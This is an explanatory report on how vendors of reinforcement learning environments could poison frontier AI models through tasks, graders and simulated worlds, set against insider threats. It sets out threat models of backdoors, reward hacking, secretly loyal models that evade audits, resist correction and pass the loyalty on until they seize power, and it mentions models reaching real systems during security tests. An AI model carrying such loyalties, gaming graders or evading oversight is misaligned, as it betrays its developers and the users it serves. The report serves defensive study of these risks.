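# Third-Party Vendors of Reinforcement Learning Environments as a Route for Poisoning AI Models

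## How AI developers came to buy training environments

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practices some kind of work, such as repairing a program or booking a room on a website, and receives a score for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of these environments themselves. Since 2024 they have also bought many from outside vendors, who therefore help decide which behavior is rewarded.

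Outsiders therefore have some influence over the most capable AI models in use. A dishonest vendor, or a hacker who has broken into an honest one, might be able to change how such a model behaves without entering the developer's systems. The method would be data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training material so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model acts normally the rest of the time. Because the altered material would arrive inside something the developer buys, this would also be a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by compromising something the target buys or downloads from others.

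### Environments, tasks and graders

A language model first learns from very large collections of text. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model acts. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model tries a task and an automatic check, rather than a human rater, scores the attempt.

According to Barber and Denain, who studied the new industry for the research group Epoch AI, developers need environments and tasks for this. An environment consists of the actions the model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and whatever determines their effects, such as files, settings and the state of a simulated application. A task is an instruction to the model together with a grader, which determines whether, or how far, the model met the objective. People in the industry use these terms loosely. Some use "environment"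 to mean a single software container with one task, and others use it to mean a collection with many. Vendors often build and sell environments and tasks together.

A coding task can be built from a git repository, which holds a program's code and the history of its changes. The repository is set to a point when the program had a known bug, which the model must fix. The environment supplies an operating system and tools to edit and run the code, and the grader runs the program's tests to check that they pass. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how such tasks were made for a public collection called SWE-rebench. The collection's makers began with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 openly licensed projects. They kept only changes that the project had accepted, that described the problem properly and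 that came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each. The makers then ran the tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting pool.

Only the tests determine success in such a task, so the grader gives the same score to every solution that passes them. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed pointed out that many different solutions will usually pass, some much better designed than others.

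Other environments are copies of websites. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a vendor builds an imitation of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters. The model might be asked to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates. It receives a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typed text, and the grader then compares its final answer with the correct one. Such an environment can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds just one because setting up a repository costs little.

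For many tasks, no program can tell a good result from a bad one. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) lists the alternatives as a second language model acting as judge, a checklist, or a comparison between pairs of answers. Lee advises developers to use a programmatic check wherever one exists, since it is faster, cheaper and more consistent than a judging model. In medicine, there is often no such check. Alterra Labs, a New York startup, puts models into simulated patient cases in which they must decide, for example, which tests to order. Clinicians then assess the choices, and the company turns their assessments into scoring criteria and rewards, according to *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round* (Shao, 2026). These rewards reflect the clinicians' professional opinions, which a developer's engineers would usually have little basis for questioning.

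### How a score changes a model

During training the model attempts the same task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in 2024, compares the rollouts in such a group with one another. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

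$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The training algorithm makes everything the model wrote and did in that rollout somewhat more probable in future if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, within limits that keep any single update small.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, scoring 1 once and 0 the other seven times. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. If four of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only +1. When a fraction *p* of the group succeeds, the advantage of a success is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as successes become rarer. One success in a group of 64 gets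 about +7.9. Some published variants of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. In the eight-attempt example with one success, they would give advantages of +0.875 and −0.125, so the success would still weigh seven times as much as any one failure.

Training thus strongly reinforces a rare behavior that the grader rewards, and developers look for tasks that the model rarely solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

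If the only high-scoring attempt out of eight relied on a trick, the formula still gives it the +2.65. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. In one known form, a model that is supposed to fix a bug looks up later versions of the code, in which a human has already fixed it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that it takes many rounds of revision to achieve. Reward hacking normally begins with an honest mistake by whoever built the task, but a grader deliberately built to reward the wrong thing would affect the model through the same arithmetic.

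A bad grader can strengthen only behavior that the model already shows occasionally, because when all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Other training tasks also dilute its effect. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, and each contributed a tiny share of the updates.

Developers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one vendor told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability) by ten or twenty to one. Developers also collect successful rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given examples. A single good example can be enough for this, with no group to compare it against, so the limit on graders does not apply. Vendors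 often cannot tell which use a customer makes of their product. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models, while logs of old rollouts go back into earlier stages of training. A flaw in a product bought in 2025 could therefore still affect a developer's models years later.

### The rise of the vendors

Barber and Denain date the present wave to o1, which OpenAI trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers and released in 2024. Developers had already used reinforcement learning on language models, mainly with human ratings as the reward, but after o1 they put far more computing power into it. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone.

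The shift created a shortage of training tasks. Text for the first stage of training was already available on the internet, but most reinforcement learning tasks had to be created. Math problems came first because their answers are easy to check. Coding tasks followed and still account for much of the demand. By the start of 2026, the growth was in office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, and building spreadsheets.

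Scale AI was the largest supplier of training data at the start of this period, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. In 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion, a price reported in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026). Kourabi and Patel write that several of Scale's customers then mostly stopped using it because they did not want Meta to see which data they were asking for, a confidentiality concern separate from the risk that a vendor might poison the data.

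By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 startups selling environments. Nearly all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some hire programmers overseas to copy the look and behavior of sites like DoorDash. Others specialize, as Mechanize does in software engineering. Small firms can still sell to the leading developers. Halluminate, a San Francisco company that builds environments for financial work, had nine people in October 2026. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Fortune that four of the top five American developers of closed models were paying customers and that annualized revenue had reached the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

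The environments these companies sell are getting harder to understand quickly. In one task from a Halluminate benchmark, a model must mark up a contract document using a 160-file archive, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. Wu estimates that the complexity of the company's environments has to double every six to eight months for the newest models to keep learning from them. People who check such a task for errors or tampering have to work through the same material.

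Investors kept funding specialists through 2026, and some of these investors work for the AI developers that buy the environments. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from backers who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Individual researchers from the same three developers invested in Halluminate. Plato, which simulates whole jobs, raised $16 million in October from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Established firms from other industries have also entered the market. In May, the security company Bugcrowd began selling environments made from open-source software with real vulnerabilities. The company says it has hundreds of thousands of environments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd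 launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026).

Much more money goes through the data contractors, larger vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake that used to sell mainly human-labeled data. Unlike small startups, they have a long list of professionals to call on. As one founder told Barber and Denain, "They have the guys." The vendors pay these professionals as contractors to design tasks, write reference solutions and specify what the grader should reward.

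Mercor's figures are the best documented. The company started in 2023 as a recruiting tool. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of that came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to contractors. These revenue figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and that 茄子 (2026) summarizes in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Mercor's co-founder Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Foody also writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in November, at double its October 2025 valuation, and that its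 annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Also in 2026, a security breach led Meta to suspend its work with Mercor.

Snorkel AI made a similar change. Researchers from Stanford founded it in 2019 to sell software tools, and it now sells finished datasets and environments. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported its September funding round. According to 張, its annualized revenue had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. Scale AI still sells data, and it wrote in February that nearly half of its new data projects involved environments.

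Developers also make environments themselves, and one founder saw "substantially more in-housing" by early 2026. Working in-house avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training plans secret. In some fields, especially AI research, the developer's own staff also know the most. OpenAI has been building its own human-data team, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" since its launch. In-house work still involves outside contractors, such as those who work on OpenAI's internal platform, Feather.

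Product companies also supply some environments, since they know the details of their own software best. Anthropic partners with Benchling on biology workflows, and OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think the partners probably help build environments or tasks. Google hardly needs such partners for office work because it owns Docs, Sheets and Drive.

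Prime Intellect, at the open end of the market, runs a public collection called the Environments Hub. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect researcher Will Brown compares the hub to GitHub, where programmers share code. He also says that an environment is essentially the same thing as the tests developers report when they release a model, and that using it for training instead of measurement improves the model. According to Lee, the hub offered more than 500 environments from its community by March 2026, each a software package that works with any training system. Lee also cites a research project that generates environments automatically for about $4 each. At that price, building costs hardly matter, and Lee sees grader quality as the remaining bottleneck.

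AI developers buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new vendor's first customer, and wants many suppliers to push prices down. They think it has responded to the burden of managing so many vendors by requiring standard technical frameworks and building a platform for dealing with them. OpenAI, in their estimate, buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall; it has bought copies of hundreds of websites. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams buy their own environments. These are outside analysts' judgments, and the developers have not published their vendor lists.

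### What environments cost

Barber and Denain give the most detailed public account of prices. They gathered information from 18 people at environment startups, leading developers and "neolabs", the industry's term for newer and smaller AI companies. Nine spoke with them on calls and nine answered by text or email. Four more people checked the findings without adding any. They quote their sources anonymously. Averages computed from 18 people in a secretive business would be unreliable, and founders have reasons to overstate prices. But a price range that two or more sources gave independently is probably about right for the turn of 2026.

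| What the developer buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with one vendor | often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

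One interviewee gave the $300,000 figure, and two founders separately reported the exclusivity premium. The premium matters for security because a developer that declines to pay it gets a product that its competitors may also be training on, so one bad task could reach several companies' models. It is unclear how often competitors train on the same product, though Kourabi and Patel say that most of the startups sell under exclusive contracts.

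Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Prices for the most expensive tasks have probably risen since the interviews. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said on their podcast that developers were paying more than $10,000 for the best software engineering tasks, each of which can take a human engineer a full day to design, according to 许's Chinese summary, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*.

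### How much developers spend

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough for more than half a million tasks at $2,000 each. People in the field quote this figure more than any other, although the report described a discussion, not a purchase. In January, Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's actual spending at only tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing has invested in Bespoke Labs and would benefit from a growing market, so its low starting figure is more credible than a high one would have been. The two figures could both be right if Anthropic planned a very steep increase or if the larger one covered more kinds of data.

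Later estimates are larger and vaguer. In September 2026, 張 cited a SemiAnalysis figure of about $1 billion a year per leading developer, but this covers all human-made training data, not just environments. The July podcast put the leading developers' combined budgets for the year above $10 billion. The Chinese summary calls this money "data" in one place and "RL environment data" in another, and the difference may amount to billions. Cai (2026), in *State of Data*, gives the highest estimate, $10–15 billion per developer per year, without explaining what it includes. Nobody has published a figure for environments alone that is based on developers' own financial records. The vendors' revenues are better established. By the autumn, Mercor and Snorkel had combined annualized revenue of well over $2 billion, with Mercor's share coming mostly from AI developers, though environments are only part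 of what either company sells.

Some of the vendors' customers are Chinese. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, again with no separate figure for environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. Mercor is looking for customers among Chinese developers and plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

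Even the high estimates of spending on environments are small compared with spending on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $1 billion the company had discussed spending on environments over a full year would have covered about nine days of computing power and infrastructure.

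## Three views of how dangerous the vendors are

People who have thought about poisoned AI models disagree about how dangerous the vendors are. Some consider a vendor the easiest way to reach a leading model. Others think that route is hard and worry more about executives, employees and spies inside the developers. The companies that buy and sell environments mostly talk instead about graders that accidentally reward the wrong thing and about leaks of confidential information.

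### The vendor as the cheapest way in

Andrew Draganov, who researches data poisoning, made the case for the first view in a short note on the web forum LessWrong. An attacker could scatter altered text across the internet and hope that a developer collects it for the first stage of training, but Draganov thinks that bribing one person at one of the developer's vendors would currently be cheaper, easier and more likely to work. Draganov also thinks that vendors get far too little scrutiny compared with developers, and wants the law to require security screening.

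The comparison with the open internet is plausible, though the argument has no figures to support it. Someone who posts altered text online can't control whether it gets through a developer's filters or whether the developer trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call this a "spray and pray" operation. A developer that pays $1,000 for a task presumably means to train on it. Banerjee and Aarne also think that developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than text from the internet. Developers know that attackers post poisoned text in public, but they may underestimate the threat from people with inside access. Post-training also comes later, which leaves less training afterward that might erase what the attacker planted.

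An attacker could gain a lot by poisoning a model. A state that wants to plant flaws in other countries' software normally has to work on one system at a time, while defenders keep finding and repairing the holes. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence in 2028 instead poisoning a single coding model that writes software for American banks, defense contractors and government agencies. The model adds slightly more security flaws than usual, and only to code that looks American. When the developer's researchers notice nine months later, nobody can tell which of the new code is safe. The attackers in this scenario poison public code rather than a vendor's tasks, but the damage would be the same.

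Much of the recent research concerns secret loyalties, which could be more dangerous than the backdoor in that story's coding model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power to arrange such a loyalty. If a developer publishes rules that require a model to favor someone, the loyalty is open, and critics and customers can object to it.

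Secret loyalties differ in how often they are active and in how much the model decides for itself. A model with a simple backdoor would take a single fixed action, such as adding a certain flaw to a program, and only after a particular signal. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and do whatever it judged would help the principal most.

In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, so it is not a known case of tampering, but it gives some idea of how a widely used model could favor one person without any disclosure.

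*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note that the research group Forethought presents as rough, describes the worst case. It begins when AI systems do nearly all of a developer's research. One of these systems is secretly loyal to some principal and tampers with the development of its successors so that they share this loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most capable systems serve that principal, and they seize power on the principal's behalf. The attacker would have to succeed only once, since each generation would pass the loyalty to the next. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

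Hovde (2025), policy director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that American developers could come to depend on data companies controlled by a rival country. In the worst case, the rival could use poisoned data to sabotage American AI. Hovde gives at least as much space to trade secret theft and the risk that a rival comes to dominate the market.

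Hovde also thinks that foreign vendors are good for the market as long as they gain more from a reputation for reliable data than from doing a government's bidding. That incentive should restrain a company's owners, but it would do less to restrain a single employee who has taken a bribe, the case that concerns Draganov.

### Easier routes inside the developer

In October 2025 Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, rated the plausibility of various ways to give a model a secret loyalty, and gave tampering with RLVR a low rating. Banerjee wrote that an attacker could do it by subverting the environments, but could not say concretely how this would work.

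| Route to a secret loyalty | Banerjee's rating, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| An automated AI researcher finds a new method for the attacker | Very high |
| Changes to the written principles that an AI judge uses to rate answers | High |
| Instructions in the developer's standing prompt to the model | High if disguised, low in plain text |
| Fine-tuning on examples of the unwanted behavior | Medium |
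| Innocent-looking data that carries over another model's traits | Medium |
| Tampering with the tools and document search around the model | Medium |
| Corrupting the people who rate a model's answers | Low |
| Subverting RLVR environments | Low |
| Poisoning the text for the first stage of training | Low |

The highest-rated routes all require access to the developer's own systems or documents. A vendor has no obvious way to edit a developer's written principles or standing prompt.

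Only some of Banerjee's reasons for doubting that anyone would corrupt human raters apply to environment vendors. Banerjee argues that an attacker would have to do a huge amount of rating personally or recruit the crowdworkers who do it. Those crowdworkers are anonymous and therefore hard to find, and bribing them would probably leave a paper trail. Employees of a nine-person startup have little anonymity, and an attacker would not need to bribe a large group of them, because whoever writes a grader determines the score of every attempt at that task. The paper trail would still be a risk to the attacker.

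The low rating for RLVR is less well supported. Not knowing how an attack would work is a reason to be unsure about it, but only a weak reason to call it unlikely. *Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, has since filled part of that gap by studying an attack in which a grader gives a model poisoned rewards.

A better argument for the low rating is that a grader can strengthen only behavior the model already shows, and most models probably never act on behalf of a hidden principal during ordinary tasks. A dishonest grader could more easily encourage a bad habit that models already have, such as careless programming. This limit on graders does not apply to the sample solutions that vendors sell for fine-tuning.

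Banerjee has since given post-training more weight. Banerjee and Aarne name poisoned post-training data as one of the two main ways to attack a model. The other is poisoned text for the first stage of training, which had also been rated low. They write that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker would usually need insider access. Yet they also advise developers to treat data from outside companies such as Scale AI with extra suspicion. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a vendor is a private source whose staff can alter the product without working for the developer. Banerjee and Aarne's examples of post-training data are fine-tuning examples and human ratings, so it is unclear whether Banerjee would now rate RLVR environments any higher.

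In May 2026, Banerjee worried most about company leaders and states. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) wrote that senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems directly, use versions of a model that have no safety training, and get around security and monitoring. They will also be among the last to lose their roles once AI automates research. Banerjee expects that by then several states will have secret access through insiders at the leading developers.

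Banerjee and Aarne make a similar case about executives, who can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the company's internal reviews. Junior engineers are a risk because they handle training data and models every day and attract less attention than executives. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap when a state recruits an employee.

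Draganov's own research partly supports this view. *Insider Training*, by Draganov and colleagues, describes internal attackers, such as employees, as the most capable threat because they have direct access to training data and rewards. This is compatible with the argument about bribery, which compares a vendor only with the open internet. A vendor's employee costs less to recruit than a developer's employee, who could do more damage.

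Insiders would also have an advantage in timing. Banerjee points out that if an attacker plants a loyalty nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months of legitimate training could wear it away unless the attacker has also trained the model to resist correction. Banerjee thinks this would probably be too difficult for one researcher alone and that an attacker would direct one of the developer's automated AI researchers to do it. A vendor has no such assistant at the developer and doesn't control when the developer uses its product or what training comes afterwards.

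Developers' security measures suggest that they take insider threats seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic disclosed that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure staff after they join. These defenses might eventually strengthen Draganov's argument, because a vendor's employees become more attractive targets as it gets harder to place or recruit someone at a developer.

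### Faulty graders and leaked secrets

Developers and vendors talk mostly about quality, and sabotage does not come up in the published interviews. One researcher at a developer told Barber and Denain that people hastily build copies of websites with AI, and that these are often too buggy to use. Another researcher, at a newer AI company, wanted to know how to stop contractors from handing their work to a language model and how to be sure that anyone had checked it. A vendor's founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard.

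The practical case for these priorities is strong. Honest mistakes are common, and each one can waste computing power or teach a model to cheat. Draganov, Forethought and Hovde describe what an attacker could do, but none cites a case of a vendor doing it. A developer with a limited number of engineers can reasonably assign them to fix known flaws.

Chinese developers have a similar problem. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, call unreliable environments from Chinese data vendors one of the most pressing issues they see. They report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in the record of code changes. Such a leak can let a model find the answer without solving the problem.

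CMLKevin and Sun report, based on conversations with employees, that Chinese developers assign too few people to alignment and harm reduction because managers want senior researchers to improve the models' abilities and consider delays too expensive. They estimate that each of the main companies has only five to ten people on this work. CMLKevin and Sun want to place their own auditing team inside these companies, which gives them a reason to stress the problem. The flaws in Xiaomi's environments are easier to verify than these staffing claims because the environments are public.

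Buyers have also acted on their fear of leaks, as several of Scale AI's customers did after Meta's investment. After hackers broke into Mercor in 2026, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treated the breach largely as a threat to the American lead in specialized training data. Theft hurts the victim even if the thief never changes a file, and it helps competitors immediately. Poisoning would benefit an attacker only if its effect on the model survived the rest of training.

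The buyers' priorities are good evidence of what wastes their time and money, but weaker evidence about sabotage. Engineers can spot a faulty grader when a model's scores rise but its work doesn't improve. A skilled saboteur would want the model to behave normally in tests, so successful sabotage would be much harder to notice. Barber and Denain asked about quality and how developers use environments, and a vendor's founder has little reason to volunteer that someone could bribe the staff.

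Accidental flaws may help a saboteur. If most environments in a collection have a leak, a deliberate one will look like another mistake, and the person responsible can claim it was one. Because the two look alike, a developer that gets better at finding accidental flaws should also catch some deliberate ones.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on how much access a vendor has, how much poison an attack needs, whether the developer would detect it, how secure the vendors are, and what other options an attacker has.

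The main issue with access is how closely a vendor's employee resembles an insider. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders dangerous partly because they can study the filters meant to catch poisoned data. A vendor normally can't see those filters and often doesn't know how a customer uses its product. But Hovde notes that successful data companies work closely with their customers during parts of training and can learn a great deal about the models. Staff at a large contractor who work with the developer every week are probably much closer to insiders than staff at a startup that delivers a finished website copy.

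The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants. In October 2025 Banerjee assumed, for the sake of argument, that a sophisticated secret loyalty would take at least 100 times as much as a simple backdoor. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* gives a reason to expect a difference of this kind: the model must learn who the principal is and what would help them, and then apply this in unfamiliar situations. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model already knows who a well-known principal is and roughly what that principal wants, so an attacker would have much less to teach it.

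Training could also overshoot. In an example from Banerjee, an attacker tries to make a model subtly favor North Korea's leader but ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which testers would be more likely to notice. Banerjee sees little evidence so far that this problem would stop an attacker. If small doses of poisoned data work, it matters less that any one vendor supplies only a small share of a developer's tasks.

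The evidence on detection is mixed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question a model mostly failed to find its loyalty, while monitoring of the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. This suggests that developers who inspect what they buy are better placed to catch poisoning. But Banerjee and Aarne cite another experiment in which a judging model failed to filter out the poisoned data even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

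Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than bad goals that a model develops without any attacker. Two of them are weaker when the attacker works at a vendor. The first is that an attacker would have to give instructions to automated AI researchers, and a developer can monitor the messages its employees send to them. An attacker at a vendor might never use those systems. The second is that a loyalty planted at one developer will probably be absent at the others, so models from different developers can check one another's work. A vendor that sells the same tasks to several developers could affect all of them, though exclusive contracts would limit the overlap. Banerjee allows an exception if a single actor can compromise every leading developer.

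Two of the other reasons hold up better. First, auditors could test a model for loyalty to each principal, since Banerjee counts about 25 who deserve high priority, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. Second, a developer that identifies an attacker can shut that person out, although Banerjee concedes this works less well against a state. The remaining reason, which Banerjee calls weak, is that defenders might copy the attacker's method and learn what signs it leaves.

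The part of Draganov's argument about vendor security has the least support. Draganov asked whether vendors get any security screening but didn't claim to know the answer. If people apply to Anthropic under false identities, they could presumably also apply to a company that recruits many contractors online. An attacker might not need to recruit anyone if a vendor's computers are easy to break into. But to poison a model, the intruder would have to be able to change tasks before delivery, not just copy them.

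How dangerous vendors are could depend most on what other attacks are possible. Forethought suspects that developers can't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with an altered copy. If so, an insider could train a secretly loyal copy separately and swap it in, which Forethought thinks could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. An outsider couldn't do this and might still prefer to go through a vendor. If developers make such replacements impossible, more attackers will have to rely on altering training data, some of which comes from vendors.

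## What vendors and their contractors can see and change

A purchased coding task is usually a small collection of files. Developers and vendors rarely publish the formats they agree on, but an open format called Harbor gives a good idea of the contents. According to Harbor's *Overview*, a task consists of an instruction, a description of the software environment, a sample solution and a test script. The script must produce a number, which is the model's reward. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a guide to Harbor, also lists a settings file for time limits and computing resources.

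Anyone who can edit these files before training can affect what the model learns from the task. Several people usually have this access, and the developer may not know who they all are.

### From the contractor to the training run

No vendor or developer appears to have published the full history of a single task, but their accounts of the separate stages fit together fairly well.

The person who drafts a task often has the most control over it. According to Mechanize's description of the job, one engineer there spends about a week thinking of the idea for a task, building the grader and doing the quality assurance. Freelancers can have nearly as much control. An advertisement on the hiring site OpenTrain sought contractors anywhere in the world to work about 15 hours a week, building both the environment and the reference solution for programming tasks.

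Larger environments divide the work among more people. Brendan Foody of Mercor described one for legal work in the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from leading firms outlined a project they had worked on, including the messages, emails and files it would have produced. AI models wrote much of that material, and Mercor loaded it into copies of Google's office programs. The lawyers also supplied questions for the model and criteria for grading its answers. A lawyer can therefore change the grading criteria but probably not the copied programs.

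Contractors can read everything in a task they are drafting, but they may not know who will buy it. Mercor's job advertisement *Technical Reviewer* describes the client only as "a leading AI lab".

The record of who wrote a task can be sparse. Harbor's task-creation tool can store authors' names and email addresses, but whoever creates the task types these in and may leave them out. Vendors presumably also have payment records and a history of edits, which would be harder to fake. It is unclear how long they keep these or whether a developer can ask for them.

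The draft then goes to the vendor's reviewers. Turing, another data contractor, put each of more than 1,000 tasks through four roles (trainer, reviewer, calibrator and auditor), according to its *Building a hard-tier RL task suite for real-world codebase exploration*. People in these roles can read the whole task, and some can presumably edit it. Programmers who maintain shared grading code can affect every task that uses it with one change. Turing also ran AI models on the tasks and collected more than 5,000 attempts, so it had some record of how the tasks worked before delivery.

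Reviewers can be outsiders too. Mercor offered its reviewer a contract at $80–100 an hour. Crossing Hurdles, a recruiting firm, advertised a job with the same title and pay on behalf of an unnamed partner. If this was the same job, two companies stood between the developer and a person checking its environments.

Once the vendor delivers the files, the developer has its own copy, which its staff can read and rewrite in full. Later edits on the vendor's computers shouldn't affect that copy. Anthropic has advertised for a research engineer to manage technical relationships with data vendors and evaluate their data and reward design, according to the job site Jobverse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that all the company's training environments must now follow an agreed specification. Anthropic introduced this rule after freezing changes to the environments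 for about a month in April. It has not said how many of those environments it bought.

The vendor normally has no part in the training run. The developer runs the task and keeps the records, which can be enormous. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, some from reinforcement learning environments, while investigating how its models had reached real computer systems during security tests. Vendors probably don't routinely receive such transcripts, so the people who know best what a task was supposed to teach may not see what the model did with it.

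### The power that each part gives

A person who controls only the instruction can't choose which behavior is rewarded. They can set the situation in which the model practices, including a backdoor's trigger, which the model has to encounter during training. But the instruction is short, and a reviewer is more likely to read it in full than any other part of the environment.

The simulated world has far more places to hide something. It may contain hundreds of documents, or web pages that appear only after certain clicks. *Malice in Agentland*, a 2026 conference paper about models that learn from records of web browsing and tool use, treats poisoning the environment as a separate route from poisoning the records directly. The researchers found that attackers could plant backdoors at several stages of the supply chain. The environment probably matters because a model's behavior depends on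 what it reads. If someone alters the pages, the recorded behavior may change, and the developer may train on that recording.

Some simulated worlds also contain other agents. *Fox in the Henhouse* studies reinforcement learning in which the trained agent practices alongside agents from outside suppliers. In its experiments, an attacker planted a backdoor in the trained agent through ordinary interactions, without access to the rewards or the trained agent's parameters. The paper concerns reinforcement learning in general, so the result may not carry over to language models. It could become more relevant if Foody is right that vendors will increasingly add virtual coworkers to their environments.

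Whoever controls the grader decides which of the model's existing behaviors reinforcement learning rewards. Tampering with the grader may be difficult to spot, because modern graders can be hard to read. Turing's grader, for example, combined six kinds of check, each with its own weight, including exact answers, keywords, custom scripts and the opinion of a judging model. It also checked whether the model had evidence for its answer and subtracted points for using tools meant as distractions. Turing designed these layers to stop models from cheating, but they also require a human reviewer to understand how the pieces interact, since a small change to one weight could change which of two attempts scores higher.

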